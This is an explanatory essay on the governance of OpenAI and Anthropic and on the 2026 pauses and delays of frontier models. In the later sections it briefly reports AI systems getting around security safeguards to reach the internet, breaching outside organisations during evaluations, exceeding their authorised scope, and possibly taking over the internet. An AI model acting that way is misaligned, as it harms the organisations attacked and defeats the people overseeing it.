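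The other explanation is that the directors had a workable power and used it badly. They had not prepared Microsoft or senior managers for the decision, and they replaced their first interim chief executive within three days. When employees asked what Altman had done, the directors gave them no convincing answer. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but too quickly and without a full inquiry. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety. The new board published only a summary of the firm's review.

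The directors' mistakes probably made the staff revolt larger, since employees who had seen strong evidence of dishonesty might have stayed. But even a well-prepared board would have needed many employees to accept its reasons, and a dispute about the pace of development would have been harder to win, because slower development threatened the value of employees' shares. The board had real power, but it depended on the staff's consent. That power also gave the directors some leverage in the negotiations. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman had to accept an investigation into the events.

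During the crisis, a board with a public mission tried to remove a leader whom investors and staff preferred, so the events did not test whether investors would dismiss a cautious leader. Pressure from employees could also protect a cautious leader, if they shared that leader's aims and another company would hire them.

### The restructuring and the attorneys general

A year after the crisis, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. In April 2025, critics including three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. According to Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, they objected that it would eliminate most of the safeguards OpenAI had called important to its charitable purpose. The plan would also reportedly have removed the caps on investors' profits.

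Musk, who had helped fund the original nonprofit and now ran a competitor, had already sued. He alleged that OpenAI and Altman had betrayed the mission by working with Microsoft to make money from the technology. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, typically only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. The two attorneys general were therefore far more important than any investor or outside critic.

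OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and completed a revised restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

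The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, regardless of how many of these shares it owns. Its stake could fall from 26 to 10 percent and it would still choose every director, whereas the foundation in the earlier example lost control when it sold new shares.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can order the company to take precautions or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. California's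 attorney general secured similar safety commitments and a promise that OpenAI would remain in the state.

These conditions give a cautious leader at OpenAI good legal protection. If an investor complained that a delay had cost money, the directors would have to ignore the loss. The conditions do much less to ensure that a cautious leader is appointed. When OpenAI restructured, every member of the foundation's board except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board, and Altman was a member of both. The foundation was therefore supervising a company that most of its own directors helped to run. Jennings gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, but two would still be a small minority.

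The foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success, because its 26 percent holding gains $26 billion for every $100 billion rise in the company's value. It can spend that money only on its charitable purposes, but directors who hope to fund medical research, for example, may still be reluctant to slow the company down. In terms of the earlier models, the foundation is a public owner that partly shares an investor's motive.

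OpenAI may later have to persuade stock-market investors to accept these terms. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. According to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, OpenAI had not decided when to list because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the company's board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. The trust is supposed to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust owns a single special share that pays nothing and has no vote on general matters.

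Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, is also a trustee.

The trust gained its influence gradually. Under the original terms, it would elect three of five directors eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion or in May 2027, whichever came first. By the time the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the trust elected four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

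The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can act only through the directors they elect and have no authority over daily management or strategy. To remove him, they would have to persuade their four directors to vote for it or replace those who refused.

An empty seat can remove that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a user of the LessWrong forum, describes the board shortly before the listing. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May, and five months later the trust had not filled the seat. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably would have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but not in a vote on whether to release a model. The trust could have restored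 its majority at any time by filling the seat.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven founders acquired a second kind of control when the company listed. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that shareholders were asked in September to approve it. A company owned by the founders now holds one share that always carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, however many shares are sold to the public. Those matters include the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

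Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces parts of the design to both men and to the New York Times, where a special class of shares lets the Ochs-Sulzberger family elect most of the board. At Anthropic, the trust can elect most of the board, and its founders' extra votes cover nearly everything else.

Unlike Zuckerberg, Amodei cannot use the founders' votes on his own. Each founder who remains in the group has one vote on how to use the special share, and a majority decides. With all seven in the group, Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need two more founders to agree with them. If departures reduced the group to three, the two of them would be a majority. When the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO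 reveals who will really control Claude*). Public investors could therefore decide a general vote if the founders could not agree.

The founders' position also affects the trust. In October, before the listing, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. But Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and loops presumed that the agreement allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

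After the October filing, the AI commentator thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through another special class of shares, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely in proportion to the shares each has pledged to charity. Employees who have given up the most personal wealth therefore have the most influence. They may be less eager than other staff to raise the share price, but they are also likely to be loyal to the founders.

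If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei because they thought he was moving too fast, and the founders and employees supported him, they could use their votes to overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign instead. The trust therefore has less power over a popular leader than you would expect from its four seats. The same votes would protect a cautious Amodei if investors demanded that he go faster.

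If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders' and employees' special shares then disappear, ending the founders' control. The trust would keep its seats, so its power would be greatest after most of the founders had left.

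From then on, directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes this as an old defence against hostile takeovers. A buyer who acquired the right to elect all seven directors would normally need two elections to replace a majority. Even if someone with no interest in the mission acquired the trust's special share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit.

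### What the leaders stand to gain

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, though that figure may include some stock options. The shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83 and $27 billion at the first day's opening price. The other six founders each held almost as many. Together the seven own a little under a tenth of the company if all stock options are counted, which is far less than their share of the votes.

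They have also pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If the shares rise by 10 percent from the offer price, Amodei's holding would gain about $2 billion, of which he would keep $400 million. The pledge weakens his personal reason to hurry, but he may still want a higher price because it would give his chosen causes more money. Rivals also can't rely on a pledge as much as on a share class, unless the founder has already handed over the shares.

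A leader's shareholding seems a poor guide to how fast that leader wants to move. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and he received none in the 2025 restructuring, so he has less financial reason for haste than any other leader in the table. Yet he led OpenAI through its rapid commercial growth, and during the crisis his employees had a more direct financial interest in his return than he did.

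### Whether formal control is enough

The main legal criticism of these structures is that the people with votes may not control the company. Weiss argues that investors, suppliers and founders can influence mission-minded directors by controlling the money, computers or knowledge that the company needs. Even directors who fully share the public's goals may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Weiss adds that outside directors may know less about the technology than the founders on the board, and too little to recognise a danger.

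Weiss is also sceptical of the profit caps that OpenAI has since abandoned. A large technology company may invest to get early access to a model or to sell more computing power, and a cap on its dividends does not affect either benefit. Capped investors may even oppose spending on safety now for a larger gain later, since the cap would stop them from sharing in that gain.

Legal duties add less protection than they seem to, because the law protects directors who choose caution but does not force them to choose it. Directors of an ordinary company can put safety first if they can plausibly argue that it serves shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Directors of a public benefit corporation can do so more easily. But according to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, people harmed by the company cannot sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit, and shareholders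 who try must overcome the courts' deference to the board.

Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness. According to the company's legal advisers, Anthropic and some large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. The chapter points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it make money unsafely. One-year terms may also give trustees too little time to become committed to the role. Thezvi complains that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

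Developers reply that their structures exist to resist this pressure. Anthropic has warned investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him arguing that the money raised helps the company keep that promise.

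Weiss worried that unusual structures would drive away the capital that responsible developers need. Anthropic's listing is strong evidence against this, at least for a developer that is already successful. The company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors paid more than the planned price range, knowing they would have little say. They may have expected the structure to cost them little. Thezvi thought the filing played down both the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

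Suppliers may have more influence than shareholders. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, but their shares generally have no votes. Anthropic has agreed to pay each of them about $110 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, was among the companies that bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Google and Microsoft own parts of competing developers, so they have the same reason to want a slower race as the diversified investors in the earlier examples, but they also sell computing power and gain when developers hurry.

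Anthropic's purchase commitments could put pressure on a cautious leader even if no one threatened to dismiss them. In early November 2026 the commitments came to about $895 billion, of which nearly $70 billion was due within a year. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, and the company made an operating loss. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the listing raised about $79 billion more. A leader who delayed a model for several months could therefore make the payments due without asking investors for more money. A delay of several years would be much harder to afford, because the company is relying on growth to pay the remaining $825 billion.

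## How AI leaders and their rivals acted in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work on their most capable models, and their chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down. The year is a rough test of whether leaders with stated aims beyond profit make sacrifices for safety, and whether rivals do the same in response. The test is rough because the companies chose when to act and mostly reported on themselves.

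### A pledge dropped and a model held back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an article in Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the company, reports that version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

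Amodei ran Anthropic throughout, but the company stood to lose more and more by keeping its promise. Investors valued it at around $4 billion when it made the promise and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, nine months after dropping the promise. A cautious leader can evidently drop their own commitments as the potential gains grow, even if nobody dismisses them.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts Anthropic's mixed assessment of its old policy. In Anthropic's view, the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had been slow to act. But it had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California and New York later took up the idea. Adopting a framework would slow these rivals down only if they later delayed something because of it.

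Anthropic began withholding a model called Mythos in the month it dropped the pledge, and continued until June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, rivals used the time to catch up, and the delay was one of the year's biggest sacrifices made for the sake of restraint.

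Anthropic was more cautious about acting alone in its next proposal. In June, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz (2026) reports that Clark compared the situation to driving a car with no brake pedal. According to Tech Trenches, the accompanying pledge applied only if every rival slowed down too.

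### Pauses after the summer's breaches

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The company later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

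Both companies gave up training time, and neither made its pause conditional on what the other did. Each paused after its own breach, although the pauses look like one company matching another's restraint. A profit-maximising chief executive would also have had reason to stop, since another attack could have led to lawsuits and lost customers.

An accident at one company can still change how another sees the risk they share. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei urged every frontier developer to "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them", referring to the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

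### The September essay and the replies

Amodei proposed three steps in his essay. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would gain time for safety work without any developer losing its commercial advantage, whereas a developer that slowed down alone could not expect to keep its advantage.

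The evaluators were to have desks, badges and company laptops in Anthropic's offices, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down, and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. This is the year's clearest case of a rival matching a commitment, and the commitment was to give outsiders access, which reduces a developer's secrecy somewhat but does little to slow its work.

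Other leaders offered only verbal support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. He had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis also supported pacing.

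Zuckerberg saw less need for an industry-wide slowdown than other AI leaders did. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied one was unnecessary, and had pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests why rivals copy some practices. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own strategy, and thezvi worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice mainly to seem a good fit.

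If Amodei is right, rivals respond because they compete for staff, rather than because they fear catastrophe, as they do in models of AI races. They would be most likely to copy practices that recruits can see and that do not delay products. Policy documents and embedded evaluators fit that description better than a slower training schedule.

### OpenAI's second pause and the White House Accord

Later in September, one of OpenAI's internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its most capable models and said that this hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model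 had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI made a sacrifice by giving up a release planned for the following month, and it did not wait for rivals to do the same. But businesses would hesitate to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company interested only in profit might also have shelved it.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. New models therefore kept reaching the market despite OpenAI's restraint, but these releases are poor evidence about how rivals respond to a pause. Training a frontier model can take months, so Google and Anthropic had probably done much of the work before OpenAI paused.

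On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

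The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. It also does not address how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model each developer still gains as much from speeding up. Zuckerberg's company could therefore sign it two weeks after he had questioned the need for a slowdown. Competition law may be one reason companies have not agreed on speed among themselves. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since it could look like a cartel.

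### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it.

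Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, so the company expected to recover part of the lost time. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

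Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety research would be exempt. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) explains that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, but thinks two weeks is enough to stop a new model from improving its successor as soon as training ends. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, which leaves the company free to drop them.

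Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Both can be right, since a delay may set a company back considerably against its rivals and still do little to reduce the danger.

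Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic's documents show when pretraining was due to start, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The best evidence of the delay is the company's prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. The prospectus is more convincing than an essay because a false statement in it would carry legal risk.

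Anthropic did not make the 14-day delay conditional on what its rivals do, but it has not promised to keep to a slower pace alone. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the company would admit evaluators regardless and regarded the rest of its pacing plan as useful only if the whole industry took part. He also read the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and understood that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. The delay slightly slows the work that plan depends on.

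A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for one level of capability before moving to the next. They did not offer a new delay of their own, or specify the government's role or the consequences for a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI had been preparing before it published on the same day as Anthropic, so its publication may not have been simply a response. InfoQ reports that OpenAI released a safety framework covering a model's whole life on 18 November, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure of capability four days later. OpenAI also influenced Anthropic. Amodei credited OpenAI with assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer, and he now wanted the law to require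 such assessments from every frontier developer.

If any developer slowed in response to another, it was most likely Anthropic, whose delay came within weeks of OpenAI's September pause. A developer loses less ground by waiting when a close competitor has stopped training. But Amodei gave security and alignment as his reasons, and the summer's incidents had alarmed both companies.

| Act | Main cost | Conditional on rivals? | What rivals did next |
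|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | No | Narrowed Anthropic's lead |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | No | Anthropic reported its own partial pause, after its own breaches |
| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators, September | Some secrecy | No | OpenAI promised the same |
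| Amodei calls for limits on the pace of progress, September | None until others agree | Yes | Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed in principle, but Zuckerberg did not |
| OpenAI pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Training time and a planned release | No | Google and Anthropic released new models, and Anthropic delayed its next training run |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, announced in November | At least six weeks | No | OpenAI proposed limits on capability |

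### How investors and customers reacted

Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares fell below the offer price of $83 after the listing but then recovered, and on 30 November they rose 16 percent to $106.45, according to UA.News. The rise does not show that investors welcomed a slower pace, because the MSCI share indexes added Anthropic the same day, and the many funds that copy them had to buy its shares. A broker also published its first recommendation of the stock, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay of more than a month.

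A slowdown could even appeal to investors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so a developer that stops racing may reach a profit sooner. This would weaken the case that Amodei was sacrificing his shareholders' money, at least if rivals slowed down too. Nvidia's Huang does not think the industry needs to slow down.

Customers may be less patient than investors. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the September pledges unsettled some startups that buy from the two companies. InfoQ reports that one user replied to Amodei's November announcement by hoping Google would crush both developers. If customers leave a slower developer, its investors might not stay tolerant.

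On the day of Amodei's September essay, Altman told *Fortune* that listing OpenAI's shares in 2026 would be "ill-advised" because of growing concerns about safety. Waiting kept new investors out for a while, but it was probably a small sacrifice. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief financial officer had told staff that a listing could come as early as 2027, which already suggested that 2026 was unlikely.

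### Other explanations for the same acts

A leader's convictions are only one possible reason for these delays. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's summer pause followed incidents that the companies had to investigate. The November delay had no such trigger, which makes it better evidence of conviction. But it was partly meant to stop thieves from copying the model, and a profit-maximising company would also want to protect such an expensive asset.

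Regulators can also make a company cautious. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. Sales lost because of such an order do not count as a sacrifice by Amodei. By the end of November, Democrats were about to gain influence in Washington and calls for new restrictions were growing. A developer that slows down first may hope to shape the rules that follow.

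Critics suspect a worse motive, that Anthropic wants rules only large developers can afford to follow. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are arguing about AI rules openly and mostly distrust the industry. Even if Sacks were right about the motive, the six weeks would still be a sacrifice, but rivals could infer less from them about whether Anthropic will be cautious once it has the rules it wants.

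Anthropic warned shareholders that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. An investor who cared only about Anthropic's share price would therefore want OpenAI and Google, as well as Anthropic, to avoid such an incident.

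Meta is the most useful comparison. Its directors have no special duty to weigh a public benefit, and Mark Zuckerberg opposed a joint slowdown, yet the company still delayed Muse. A delayed release is therefore weak evidence that a company has an unusual leader or charter. Because Zuckerberg controls Meta, the delay does not show what ordinary investors would have chosen.

The Mythos delay, which lasted about four months, and the November delay, which lasted at least six weeks, are the hardest acts to explain without giving Amodei's aims some weight. They do not establish that he would accept a delay of a year, particularly as his company had withdrawn its general promise to pause. The evidence that rivals slow down in response is weaker. Rivals quickly matched statements and promises of access, but OpenAI and Anthropic each attributed their delays to their own security and safety problems.

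### A cleaner test

A better test would change the leader while leaving the owners in place. Suppose illness forced a developer's chief executive to retire, and the same board appointed someone known for delaying releases. Researchers could compare how long the developer took to release finished models under each leader. They could also check whether rivals changed their plans between the announcement and the new leader's first delay. Only a change that early would show that rivals were responding to the leader's goals.

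Nvidia's brief removal of Huang is a poor test because the company supplies AI developers and does not compete with them to build frontier models. Anthropic kept its leader while taking on new investors, so its case could show whether outside shareholders make a leader less cautious. However, these shareholders have little voting power, and the company had chosen to delay pretraining before they invested.

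The next evidence may come in January 2027, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if they are not. If embedded evaluators recorded the planned date and the reasons for any change, outsiders would not have to rely on the company's word. An extension would be most informative if Google or OpenAI had just released a stronger model, because Anthropic would be waiting while its rivals pulled ahead.
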